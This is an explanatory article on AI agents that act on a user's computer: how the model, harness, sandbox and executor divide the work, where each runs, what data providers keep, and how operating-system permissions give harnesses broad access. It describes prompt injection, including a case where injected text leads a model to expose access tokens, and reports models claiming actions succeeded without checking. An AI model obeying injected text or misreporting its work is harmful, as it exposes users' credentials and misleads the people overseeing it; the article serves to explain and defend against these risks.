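# AI agents with access to a user's computer: what runs locally, what they can reach, and how they are secured

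## What a local-access agent is and how it acts

A local-access agent is an AI system that acts on a person's own computer. The person describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent opens files, runs commands, edits documents, or controls the mouse and keyboard. Programmers were the first to adopt these agents, using them to work on code, and during 2026 the same abilities spread to general office work. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex, and the open-source OpenClaw.

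Most local-access agents have two parts. A large language model, usually on the provider's servers, produces text, and an ordinary program on the user's computer turns some of that text into actions. Much of their usefulness, and much of what goes wrong with them, comes from how the two parts interact.

### Model, harness, tool call, executor

The model is the neural network, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines as a learned function from a context to an output. The context is everything the network receives for one run, including text and, in many systems, images. The output is text. A model on its own cannot open a file. It also keeps nothing from one run to the next, as Valente (2026) points out in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, so anything that matters at the tenth step of a task has to be put into the context again at that step.

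The harness, the software around the model, does that work. It builds the context, picks out requests for action in the model's reply, applies permission rules, and repeats the cycle. Anthropic's glossary describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) takes that glossary as its starting point and proposes four conditions. An agent harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation; give the model an interface for perceiving and changing an outside environment; actively select what enters the context; and have at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. The last condition is open to doubt. A twenty-line script that passes every command straight to the operating system would fail it, but could still delete a folder just as a commercial product could. For questions of security,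 it makes more sense to count the script as a bad harness than to exclude it.

A tool call is a structured request in the model's output that contains the name of an action and its arguments, such as the command to run and the folder to run it in. The executor is the process that carries out the request. It is often the harness or a process the harness starts, but it can also be a separate program on another machine.

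Some evidence suggests that the harness affects performance as well as safety, though the commonly cited figure is weak support. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a comparison on SWE-Bench Mobile, a programming benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with the open-source harness OpenCode and 12% with the one in Cursor, a commercial code editor. The comparison covered 50 tasks, so these scores represent one solved task and six. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives a better reason to consider model and harness together, because it reports that developers now train frontier models with particular harnesses in the loop, so the harness is part of how the agent behaves.

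### Three cases

A local-access agent is an AI agent whose actions take effect on the user's own device, wherever its model runs.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to free up disk space, copies the command it gives into a terminal (the window for typing commands to the operating system), and presses Enter. By de Macedo's conditions, this chatbot is not an agent, because the person, rather than a program on the device, acted on the model's output, and there was no loop. This is true even though the result on the disk may be exactly what an agent would have produced.

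A coding agent in a cloud container reads a copy of the project, edits it and runs the tests on a server, in an environment that the provider isolates from other work. Codex Cloud works this way. IlSoftware.it's *OpenAI amplia Codex* describes how some of these hosted sessions also give the agent a browser and a full desktop to operate, and keep running after the user shuts the laptop. Even with a desktop, such an agent falls outside the definition of a local-access agent, because the desktop is not the user's. Its mistakes stay on the server until somebody copies the results off it.

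When the Codex harness runs in a terminal on the user's laptop, the files it edits are the user's own. This is true whether the model runs at OpenAI or on local hardware. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* notes that the harness allows users to substitute an open model running locally.

Ark, a small agent that Valente built for teaching and research, is a less obvious case. It copies the project into a temporary folder, works only on the copy, and shows the user each patch for approval before applying it. Ark still counts as a local-access agent because it runs the project's tests on the user's machine. Those tests are programs, and the rules that keep Ark's own file tools inside the temporary folder do not by themselves keep the tests there.

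### Fixing a failing test, message by message

Valente's benchmark for Ark includes a small, realistic example, a shop program with a bug. An off-by-one error in the code that splits the product catalogue into pages causes at least one test to fail. Suppose a user opens a terminal in the project's folder, starts Codex, and asks it to fix the failing test. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the format of what then passes between the parts.

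Codex first assembles a request to the model from three parts: general instructions, a list of available tools, and a list of input items. The tool list includes a "shell" tool for running commands, with fields for the command, the working folder and a time limit. It also includes any tools the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching outside programs to a harness. The input items begin with a message specifying which folders Codex may write to, what network access it has, and when to ask the user before running something. The user's standing instructions, if there are any, come next, followed by the current folder and the type of shell. The user's sentence about the failing test comes last. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user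 and assistant.

The permissions message describes a sandbox, a set of limits enforced outside the model on the files, processes and network an agent can use. In Codex, the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and Bolin warns that tools from MCP servers have to provide their own guardrails.

The model's reply contains a short summary of its reasoning and a tool call. In this example, the call names the shell tool, gives the command that runs the project's tests, and includes an identifier, but the command has not yet run on the laptop.

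The harness then checks the model's request against its settings. It may allow a test run inside the project folder without approval, but stop to ask the user before running a command that needs the network or writes outside that folder. The same rules exist as text in the context, which the model may not follow, and as code in the harness and sandbox, which enforces them whatever the model outputs, as long as the code is sound.

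Once the call passes the check, Codex starts the command as a new process on the laptop. The tests run, one fails, and the error message names the pagination function. Codex adds the tool call and its output, which share an identifier, to the list of input items and sends the whole list to the model again.

The harness resends the whole conversation with each request, so the total volume of data grows with the square of the conversation's length, as Bolin acknowledges. If each step adds about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the fortieth request carries 40,000 tokens, and the forty requests together carry 820,000. The model's computation is the more expensive part, but it can grow more slowly. Because the harness begins each request with an exact copy of the previous one, the server can reuse the work it has already done, and the computation then grows roughly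 in proportion to the conversation's length. Past a certain size, Codex also compacts the conversation, replacing the list with a shorter one. Ark uses a cruder method, sending only the four latest steps and a summary.

More importantly for security, this design puts the error message, and the contents of every file the agent opens afterwards, into the same context as the user's request. Prompt injection is text in this material that the model treats as an instruction. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands in a web page or an image even when they conflict with what the user asked for.

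In the example, the material is harmless. The model's next reply is a request to read the pagination file, the one after that is a request to make an edit, and a later one is a request to run the tests again. Real runs are about this short. Valente ran Ark on ten tasks with the small model gpt-5.4-mini, and the runs averaged 7.1 tool calls and 23.5 seconds. The pagination bug took six calls and 18 seconds. Six of the ten runs followed the same order: list the files, read some, propose a patch, apply it, and run the tests.

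The loop ends when the model replies with a message for the user and no tool call, for example to report that the test now passes. The user can accept the result or type a follow-up, which restarts the loop with the earlier conversation still in the context. In Ark, the model instead ends the loop with a "finish" action, and the loop stops with an error if it runs for too many rounds first. Ark's whole loop takes 18 lines of code.

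The loop stops based on the form of the model's reply, regardless of the state of the project. In another of Valente's tasks, Ark had to make the shop reject orders without a customer or products. Its patch passed every test available to the agent, and the loop ended normally, but a hidden test showed that a customer record with no identifier still produced the wrong kind of error. Ark solved eight of the ten tasks, with one run each. That is too few runs to give a failure rate, but enough to show that a run can end normally with an incorrect result.

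### The same loop on a screen

A terminal agent, like the one above, works mainly through commands and file edits. A computer-use agent works through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It follows the same loop, but with screenshots in place of most of the text.

Anthropic's example task is to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The developer's harness sends the model the task and a list of 17 possible actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking, scrolling and typing. The model first needs an image of the screen, so the harness captures one and sends it. The model's next reply contains a sentence about opening the web browser, a left click at (512, 742), and a request for a new screenshot. The harness performs the click, captures the screen again, and returns the new image. This continues until a reply contains no actions or the harness reaches a limit, which is ten rounds in Anthropic's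 sample code.

The two numbers are pixels, counted from the top left corner of the screenshot the model received, which is often smaller than the real display. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Claude Code shrinks a 16-inch MacBook Pro's screenshot from 3456 by 2234 pixels to about 1372 by 887. The harness then has to multiply both numbers by roughly 2.5 to click in the right place, so (512, 742) in the screenshot becomes about (1290, 1869) on the display. Shrinking also blurs small print, which is why the list of actions includes one that zooms in on part of the screen.

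A single reply from the model can contain several actions, such as clicking on the address bar, typing a phrase and taking a screenshot. Anthropic tells developers to run these actions in order and stop at the first failure, because the typed text goes into whatever the click selected. Batching saves time, but the model chooses the later actions before it gets a screenshot of the first one's result. If a person is meant to confirm important steps, the harness must therefore check before each action rather than once per reply. Anthropic also says that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after every step and state whether the step worked.

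Anthropic wrote these instructions for a virtual desktop in an isolated container. An agent following them becomes a local-access agent when a harness sends the same clicks to the desktop the user works on instead.

### What each interface offers

Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend the terminal or a direct connection over screen control when either is available. Anthropic calls screen control "the broadest and slowest" of Claude Code's options and recommends an MCP server if one exists for the service, then a shell command, then a browser extension, and the screen only if nothing else works. Cowork has a similar ranking. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, fetching Slack messages through a connector takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. OpenAI's *Computer Use* gives Codex users much the same advice. None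 of these pages offers measurements, but two competitors conceding the same weakness in a feature they both sell is reasonable evidence. In *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, a MacStories reviewer who spent a day with Codex's version thought highly of it but still found it slower than a skilled person who knows the application.

The terminal suits a model because commands are text, which the model already produces, and their output comes back as text, so the model doesn't have to locate or read anything on a screen. Terminal work also leaves a better record. In Codex, edits to project files show up for review, but OpenAI cautions that changes the agent makes through a desktop application may not appear there until the application has saved them to disk and the project tracks the file.

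Screen access lets an agent use the many programs that have no commands or programming interface, such as design tools, hardware control panels, the simulator in which developers test iPhone apps, and internal dashboards. It also helps with faults that are purely visual. If a settings window cuts off its footer at narrow widths, an agent with both screen and terminal access can resize the window until the fault appears, take a screenshot, find the cause in the style sheet, correct it and check the result. An agent with only a terminal would have to work from the code.

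The two interfaces overlap because an agent that can type into a terminal window has shell access. Anthropic labels terminals and code editors "equivalent to shell access" when Claude Code requests permission to use them, and then restricts Claude to clicking in them. OpenAI bars Codex from operating terminal applications or Codex itself, saying this could bypass Codex's security policies.

### Origins, and the products that combine both

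*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates coding agents from around 2023 and gives the program Open Interpreter as an early example. Screen control became more widely known in October 2024, when Anthropic released a preview of computer use with a new version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The software developer Willison identified the change as the model's ability to take a screenshot and return the coordinates of a point in it. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this, and a harness needs those coordinates to click reliably in the right place. Use of terminal agents grew faster. Claude Code brought them into wide use in early 2025, and OpenAI launched the Codex command-line program that April. Gunsilius and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that annualised spending on AI coding applications rose from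 about $4.4 billion in 2025 to $34 billion by September 2026. Some of that money goes to products other than agents on people's own machines.

In 2026 general desktop agents for people who do not write code joined them. Examples include OpenClaw, which users run on their own machines and can instruct through messaging apps, and Cowork. The two families also merged. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* announced screen control for both Cowork and Claude Code. A week later, on 30 March, Anthropic added it to the terminal version of Claude Code, according to The Tech Outlook's *Computer use feature now available in Claude Code CLI* (2026). OpenAI added screen control to the Codex app on the Mac on 16 April, as announced in its *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), and extended it to Windows 11 at the end of May, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App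 on Windows*.

By autumn 2026 the combination was a standard but unfinished feature of both companies' desktop software. Anthropic still labelled it a beta in the Claude desktop app for Mac and Windows, and a research preview in the terminal version, where it worked only on Mac. Anthropic offered neither to companies on its Team and Enterprise plans. OpenAI had expanded beyond Codex. Its *Using your computer and browser* describes plugins for the ordinary ChatGPT desktop app that let it operate other applications, a built-in browser, or the user's own Chrome, including sites where the user is already signed in.

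## Whether the model or the harness runs on the device

People call an agent "local" when its model runs on the user's device, when its harness runs there, or when its actions take effect there. Products combine these in different ways. An agent is a local-access agent if its actions take effect on the device, wherever its model and harness run. The locations of the model and harness determine who receives the contents of the user's files, who can stop a run, and what works without a network.

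### Where each part runs

In the example of the failing test, the model ran on OpenAI's servers, while the harness and the executor for the shell tool ran on the laptop. The sample tool list that Bolin prints also includes a web search tool, which comes from the Responses API, OpenAI's interface for sending requests to its models. The executor's location can therefore differ from tool to tool, and a single run can act both on the laptop and on OpenAI's servers.

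You can't tell from a product's name whether its harness runs on the user's device. Claude Code runs on developers' laptops, but Anthropic also runs it on its own cloud machines, and Cloudflare's *Harnesses* lists experimental versions of Claude Code and Codex that run in Linux containers on Cloudflare's network.

The model can also run on the user's computer. Codex sends its requests to an address in its settings, and any server that implements the Responses API can answer them. Simplified Guide's *How to use Ollama models with Codex* gives the setup for Ollama, a program that runs open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Codex then sends each request to an address on the same computer and reads files, edits code and runs commands as before.

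The table shows four combinations, with a documented product for each.

| Arrangement | Model computes on | Harness loop runs on | Tool calls take effect on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local harness, hosted model | Provider's servers | User's device | User's device | Codex CLI with an OpenAI model |
| Local harness, local open-weight model | User's device | User's device | User's device | Codex CLI with OpenAI's gpt-oss through Ollama |
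| Everything hosted | Provider's servers | Provider's servers | Provider's servers | Claude Code on the web |
| Hosted harness, executor on the customer's machine | Provider's servers | Provider's servers | Customer's machine | Claude Managed Agents with a self-hosted sandbox |

Of these, only Claude Code on the web is never a local-access agent. The last arrangement counts as one if the customer's machine is a computer that somebody uses.

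Product names make the last row easy to confuse with the first. Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments* describes a service in which a developer starts a Claude Code task from the web or a phone, Anthropic queues it, and a program on the developer's company network picks it up and starts Claude Code there. The service belongs in the first row because the harness runs on the company's machine, while Anthropic hosts the scheduling. Warp, which sells its own coding agent, also offers two self-hosted versions. Both keep code and execution on the customer's machines, but Warp starts the runs in one and the customer starts them in the other.

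One company may make the model that chooses a command while another operates the hosted machine that runs it. For example, OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, has a shell tool that works with any of these models and always runs the commands in a hosted container.

### OpenAI's client-run and hosted tools

*From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes two ways the Responses API handles tool calls. If a developer defines a custom tool, the API returns the model's tool call to the developer's program, which has to run it and send the result in a new request, so the developer needs a harness. If OpenAI hosts the tool, the API can run the loop itself, forwarding each command to a container on OpenAI's servers and streaming the output back to the model.

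The shell tool comes in hosted and local versions. According to OpenAI's *Shell*, both use the same message format, with one item for the commands the model requests and a matching item for their output. The hosted version runs the commands in a Debian Linux container that has no outbound network access unless the developer's organisation has approved particular sites and the request names them. OpenAI deletes the container's data when the container expires. In the local version, the developer's own program runs the commands on whatever machine it is on, with whatever limits the developer has built. The same command to list the files in the current folder might therefore show the contents of a scratch directory in the hosted version and of somebody's home folder in the local one.

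In both versions, the loop and the executor are on the same side of the network. Anthropic's hosted service separates them.

### Anthropic's separation of harness, log and sandbox

Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs agents for other companies. Its first version put the harness, the session record and the files the agent worked on in one container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from April 2026, explains why the company separated them.

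Some of the reasons were practical. When a container failed, its session was lost. When a session got stuck, engineers had only a stream of events to go by, in which a harness bug, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked alike. They could have opened a shell inside the container, but the container often held users' data. Customers who wanted an agent to work inside their private networks had to link those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves, because Anthropic had written the harness on the assumption that everything it worked on was in the same container.

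Another reason was that code written by the model ran in the same container as the access tokens, so a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment to expose them. An attacker with those tokens could start new sessions without the original session's restrictions. Anthropic considered giving the tokens narrower permissions, but that would have relied on an assumption about how little an increasingly capable model could do with a limited token.

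The three parts of the new design are the session, the harness and the sandbox. The session is a log of everything that happened, and the service only adds to it. The harness now runs outside the container. The sandbox is where code runs and files change. The harness sends the sandbox a tool name and an input, and gets back a string of text. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can try again in a new sandbox. If the harness fails, another one reads the log and continues from the last event.

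Credentials for outside services now stay in a vault, and a proxy adds them to requests, so neither the harness nor the generated code handles them. For Git repositories, the service instead uses the access token during sandbox setup and connects the token to the local copy, so that Git can send and fetch changes without the model handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain how this keeps the token out of reach of other code in the sandbox, which its general rule requires.

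Anthropic also reports that, on its own service, the median wait for the first piece of a response fell by roughly 60%, and the wait in the slowest 5% of cases fell by over 90%. Responses start sooner because the service no longer starts a container before every session. A harness on a laptop has no container to wait for, so the change would not speed it up.

The harness doesn't depend on what kind of machine is behind the interface. Anthropic's examples are a container, a phone and a Pokémon emulator, but it can also be a customer's computer. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes how this works. The customer starts a small worker program, which checks Anthropic's servers over outbound connections and claims waiting sessions. The model, which runs at Anthropic, requests a tool call, and the worker runs the call on its own machine and posts the result back. In the instructions' test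 task, the agent saves a description of the operating system to a file, which the customer can open to check that it describes their own machine. The worker runs on macOS as well as Linux, so that machine could be the Mac on someone's desk.

### The argument that access belongs to the harness

When a model runs on a provider's servers, it arguably has no access of its own to the user's computer, though people often speak as if it does. The access belongs to the harness or an executor. A model produces only text, while changing a file, starting a program or moving the mouse takes a process that has permission to do so on that device. In this arrangement, the harness or executor is the only such process.

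The first premise is sound. Xu and colleagues note that a model that "uses a tool" only proposes a call and cannot execute it. The premise about permissions is also correct, because operating systems allow or refuse each action based on the process that attempts it, and text on a remote server is not a process on the laptop.

Although the model itself has no access to the laptop, this gives the owner little protection if the harness offers a general shell tool and runs every command without checking it. With a tool that only empties one temporary folder, the model can choose only whether and when to empty it. A shell tool accepts any command, so text from a remote server determines what the harness does on the laptop.

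This objection is right about where decisions come from, but it doesn't refute the claim about authority, which concerns the process that the operating system allows to act. With an unchecked shell tool, all of the authority is on the laptop, while nearly all of the decisions come from the provider's servers. E2B, a company whose sandboxes can serve as executors for Managed Agents, makes the same division between Claude, which decides what work to do, and the sandbox, which contains the files, tools and network access.

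The model and the harness can change independently. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish tasks as it neared the end of its context, and added resets to the harness to counter this. When the company put Claude Opus 4.5 into the same harness, the behaviour was gone, although the model's permissions were the same. OpenAI's shell tool shows the reverse, because the same command can reach different things depending on which machine runs it. The harness and the operating system therefore limit what can happen on the device, and the model largely determines what does happen within those limits. If the harness has no checks of its own, the agent can do anything the user's account can. Because a provider can change a hosted model without installing anything on the device, an agent can also start behaving differently even if no local setting has changed.

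Running the model locally breaks a different assumption in the argument, that the model is hosted. When the model runs through Ollama, a process on the laptop computes its output and has the permissions of the account that started it. But in this setup, the process uses those permissions to load the weights and return text, while Codex still opens the files and runs the commands. Ollama is one more program on the device that needs to be free of flaws, but running locally gives the model no new way to act.

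An agent's access to a computer depends on the permissions of the process that carries out its tool calls. In Codex, that process is the harness. In Managed Agents with a self-hosted sandbox, it is a worker on the customer's computer, while the harness runs at Anthropic and has no permissions on that computer. Someone can restrict the agent by restricting the account that the worker runs under, even if no harness runs on the machine.

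The last difficulty is that the argument covers who can change the device but not who can learn what is on it. When the harness puts a file's contents into a request, a copy goes to the provider's server. This changes nothing on the device, but it can still be the outcome the user most wanted to avoid. Local permissions control whether the harness may open the file, but they don't apply to the copy, and what happens to it depends on the provider's policies.

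### Data, logs and control when the model is hosted

With a hosted model, the provider receives whatever enters the context, wherever the harness runs. According to Anthropic, Claude Code on a laptop sends all of the user's prompts and the model's outputs over the network. Companies that run the harness or the executor on their own machines keep their repositories and build products there, but tool results go to Anthropic and can include code the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*. The same page lists secrets among the things that stay on the company's machines, but if a command prints a secret, it goes to Anthropic in the tool result.

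Moving the work in-house can leave a longer record with the provider. A business that uses Claude Code in the terminal can get zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not store the conversation. Self-hosted sandboxes are not eligible. Their sessions are designed to be resumable, so Anthropic keeps the transcripts until the customer deletes them. Organisations with zero data retention also cannot use self-hosted environments for Claude Code. A company that wants both self-hosting and zero data retention has to run the whole Managed Agents service itself, which Anthropic offers as a separate product.

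Codex does more to avoid leaving a record on the server. It resends the whole conversation with each request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store the previous one. Each request includes the model's earlier reasoning as an encrypted block. Bolin explains that for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps the key to that block but not the data. The harness on the user's machine therefore handles part of the conversation that only OpenAI can read.

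Zero data retention has limits, which affect who can watch for misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced a 30-day retention period, from 9 June 2026, for prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models and others of similar capability, to support its safety work. If Anthropic flags a session for breaking its usage policy, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under zero data retention. For consumer accounts, it also keeps a flagged session's classifier scores for up to seven years. This monitoring works whether the harness runs on a laptop or is hosted, because the conversation reaches the provider either way. It covers only the conversation, so if a program that the agent started does something without printing any output, the provider sees little beyond the command that started it.

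Where the harness runs also affects who can keep the fullest log. A harness on a laptop handles every tool call and result, so the fullest record is available on the user's side, if the harness or the user saves it. When everything is hosted, the provider has that record. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes a console with a timeline in which customers can open any step of a Managed Agents session. When the harness is hosted but the executor is the customer's, each side has part of the record. Anthropic's log contains the calls and the text that came back, but network connections and running processes are visible only on the customer's side. Cloudflare, which provides machines for this arrangement, lets customers send all outbound traffic through proxies they configure and gives them a dashboard with logs. An investigator would probably need both sides' records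 to reconstruct an incident.

Stopping an agent is simplest when the harness is on the device, because the user can end the process and no further tool calls will run. OpenAI's *Local shell* tells developers who write their own loop to repeat it until the model stops requesting actions "or you decide to stop". In a fully hosted arrangement, the user can't end the process directly and has to ask the provider's service to stop it. If the loop is hosted but the executor is on the customer's machine, the customer can shut down the executor, which cuts the agent off from that machine even if the loop keeps running.

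Shutting down a machine doesn't always stop the agent, however. In Anthropic's self-hosted environments, a runner that stops responding loses its claim on a session after about 60 seconds, and the service then puts the session back in the queue for another runner. This protects against crashes, but it also means that a misbehaving agent's task may resume on another machine after someone switches off the first. To prevent this, they have to cancel the session itself.

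The party that runs the harness usually updates it too. Users of a terminal agent choose when to install a new version, and Codex users can also read what changed because its harness is open source. In Managed Agents, Anthropic updates the harness along with its models. It justifies this by citing the episode with Sonnet 4.5, after which the resets in the harness became useless and somebody had to notice and remove them. Customers avoid that work but give up control over when the harness changes. Those with their own executors still have to maintain the machines, and those with self-hosted environments must also build and update the runners' software image.

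A company can also lose one means of controlling the harness, perhaps without intending to, when it changes where the model runs. If it sends model requests from its self-hosted Claude Code sessions to Amazon's or Google's cloud instead of Anthropic's, the settings and policies that its administrators manage through Anthropic's website no longer reach those sessions. The conversation still goes to Anthropic, because the service also streams the session's events to Anthropic.

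All of these arrangements need a network connection to the model to make progress, but they differ in which machine has to be on. Anthropic's *Claude Code on mobile* recommends cloud sessions to people whose computer will be off, since these continue with the laptop closed. An agent with a local harness stops when the laptop sleeps. A session that needs a customer's executor waits in the queue until a worker connects.

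### Running the weights on the device

Running the model on the user's computer changes most of these answers. The prompts, including the file contents in them, stay on the computer. No provider keeps a transcript or can withdraw or alter the model. Once the user has downloaded the weights, the agent can fix the pagination bug offline, as long as the project's tests don't need the network.

Privacy depends on the tools as well as the model. Running the model on the device removes one large and constant flow of outgoing data, but a connected MCP server or any command the agent runs may still send data to an outside service.

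When the model runs on the device, nobody outside it can watch for misuse. The provider doesn't receive the conversation, which keeps it private but also prevents the provider from screening it. The 30-day retention rule for Anthropic's most capable models has no counterpart for weights on a user's own disk. A business that wants a record of what such an agent did, or an alarm when it does something odd, has to build it on its own machines.

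Running the model locally also doesn't reduce the harness's permissions. Codex still runs the same commands under the same account, and a malicious instruction in a file can still enter the context. Simplified Guide notes that Codex still checks whether it is working in a trusted folder when it uses Ollama, as it should, because that check concerns the harness. Moving the model onto the device helps a lot if the owner is worried about confidential files, but it does nothing to prevent files from being deleted.

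Running the model on the device requires more powerful hardware and gives up some capability. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Running GPT-OSS with Codex CLI* that the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, with 20 billion parameters, fits in 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. The larger one, with 120 billion, needs a graphics processor with 80 GB, which means a high-end workstation or a server. Vaughan gives their scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, as 60.7% and 62.4% respectively. The small gap suggests that the smaller model is nearly as capable, though one benchmark can't establish that for long tasks with many tool calls.

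Vaughan places the larger model close to o4-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in April 2025, a year before he wrote. Keeping everything on the device for privacy therefore means using a weaker model than the hosted ones. Since the model chooses the actions, a weaker one could also make more mistakes with the same permissions.

### A desktop steered from a phone

Remote Control is a Claude Code feature that lets a person start a task at a desk and continue it from a phone. The agent's process keeps running on the desktop and, according to Anthropic, makes only outbound connections. It polls Anthropic's servers for new messages, and the servers relay messages between the two devices. Anthropic runs the model, while the harness and executor run on the desktop, as they would if the person were at the keyboard. The agent is therefore a local-access agent on the desktop but not on the phone.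 The task continues if the phone's battery dies but pauses while the desktop is asleep.

A person signed in to the same Claude account can now direct a program that runs on the desktop, which previously required being at the desktop or logged in to it. The security of the desktop therefore depends partly on the security of that account. Anthropic offers a setting, off by default, that limits access to devices the user has enrolled and requires a sign-in from the past 18 hours, which the user can renew with a fingerprint or face check. The phone app also can't switch a session into the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

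While Remote Control is on, Anthropic stores the transcript, including tool activity, to keep the devices in sync. This is presumably why organisations with zero data retention can't enable the feature. Remote Control also gives the user another way to stop the agent, since ending a background task from the phone ends it on the desktop.

### A cloud agent and a synced folder

An agent can delete files from a user's laptop even when the model, the harness and the executor all run on a provider's servers (the third row of the table, with everything hosted). Suppose the agent edits documents in an online folder, and a sync program keeps a copy of that folder on the laptop. When the agent deletes a document from the online folder, the sync program removes it from the laptop too.

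The sync program deletes it. That program runs on the device with the user's permission to write to the folder, so the requirement for a local process with authority still holds. But it is neither a harness nor an executor, and it existed before the agent did. Any program on the device that accepts changes from elsewhere can turn the model's output into a local effect, whereas the argument about access assumed that only the harness or an executor could.

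When a cloud coding session works on a GitHub repository, its edits reach the laptop only when the developer fetches them, so the developer has a chance to look at them first. The sync program, by contrast, fetches everything as soon as it appears.

It makes sense to count the agent as having local access only to that folder on the laptop. If it deletes a file there by mistake, the result is the same as if Codex had deleted it, unless the storage service keeps old versions. The agent can't use the sync program to read or change anything outside the folder, and it can't run commands on the laptop. The owner can pause the sync to protect the laptop's copy, but the agent will keep working on the cloud copy, and its changes will reach the laptop when the sync resumes unless somebody reverses them online first.

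## The authority a harness holds on the device

On an ordinary laptop, the harness carries out an agent's tool calls under the user's own account. Desktop operating systems grant most permissions to accounts rather than to individual programs, so the harness has nearly all of the user's access as soon as it starts.

### A private key and the programs that can read it

On macOS and Linux, every process has a user ID, a number that identifies the account it runs under. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) compares this ID with the file's owner and applies the file's permissions for its owner, its group or everyone else. Windows does much the same with account identifiers and access lists. On all three systems, these checks don't depend on how the process will use the file.

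Suppose Maya and Tom share a Linux workstation, where Maya keeps a private SSH key, a file that lets her log in to her company's servers without a password. The file's permissions let only its owner read and write it. If Tom runs a program that tries to open the key, the kernel blocks it, but the same program succeeds if Maya runs it. Her text editor, her backup tool, a game she downloaded, and a coding harness she starts in a terminal can all read the key. The permissions protect the key only from other accounts, such as Tom's, though Maya has good reason to think of the file as locked, since the SSH program won't use a key that other accounts can read.

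If Maya has set a passphrase, the key in the file is encrypted, and a program that reads the file still needs the passphrase to use the key. Many other secrets have no such protection. The blog post *Your coding agent has your keys* lists cloud credential files, settings for GitHub's command-line tool, and the tokens that developers write into the file their shell runs at startup. The user's folders also hold browser history and the cookies that keep someone signed in to websites. Most browsers encrypt the cookies, but how well this protects them from another program in the same account depends on the browser and the operating system.

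Any program the harness starts gets the same user ID, so a project's tests run as Maya. Each program also gets a copy of the harness's environment variables, which are settings a process passes to the programs it starts. If Maya loaded an access token into her terminal before starting the harness, every test runner and package installer it launches has the token too, unless something removes it. These programs can normally open network connections, so one that reads the token can also send it to another computer.

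Maya's account does limit her harness. It can't read Tom's private files, and it can't replace parts of the operating system unless she gives it administrator rights. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents to code running in the processor's most privileged mode, where the kernel runs. Taken literally, the comparison is an exaggeration, because the kernel still checks everything the harness does. But on a personal laptop, the account's limit protects little that the owner cares about, because almost all of their documents and credentials belong to that one account.

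### Phones, browser tabs and desktop applications

Android uses the same kind of check to keep apps apart. It gives each app its own user ID, so a photo editor has no more access to a banking app's files than Tom has to Maya's. iOS gets a similar result by confining each app to its own storage. An app that needs a picture can open the system's photo picker, and the app gets access only to the picture the user chooses. Web pages have even less access. A page's scripts can't browse the user's folders, and the browser stops one site from reading another site's data.

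A coding harness could not do much under these rules, because it has to run compilers, version control and test suites from other developers on the same files. Desktop systems make this easy because programs in the same account can share nearly everything.

macOS adds some permissions for individual applications. Apps from Apple's store run in its App Sandbox, where an app must declare which protected resources it needs. Even for other apps, macOS asks the user before they read the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folders, record the screen or control other applications. When a harness runs in a terminal, however, macOS usually assigns the permission to the terminal application, so if Maya approves access to her Documents folder once, the approval covers whatever she runs in that terminal later. The hidden folder that normally contains SSH keys is not one of the folders that trigger a request.

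Windows has per-application settings for resources such as the camera and microphone, but it enforces them most strictly for packaged apps like those in its store. Traditional desktop programs, including most developer tools, mainly run with the user account's permissions. The Windows prompt for administrator approval protects the system from the user's programs, but it doesn't protect one program's files from another program.

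### Hardy's compiler

Security researchers call this kind of permission ambient authority. A process gets it from the account it runs under, without requesting it for the specific task. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, is the standard illustration of the danger, although the phrase "ambient authority" does not appear in it.

Hardy's story, which he calls "nearly true", took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and used it to collect statistics on which language features people used. The statistics file was in the same directory, so the company gave the compiler permission to write to any file there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in that directory. The operating system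 let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Having the compiler reject certain file names doesn't work well. Rejecting every name in the system directory would block people who have legitimate access and want output there, and rejecting the billing file by name would mean updating the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which one the operating system should apply to a particular file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some of its programs soon needed more than two.

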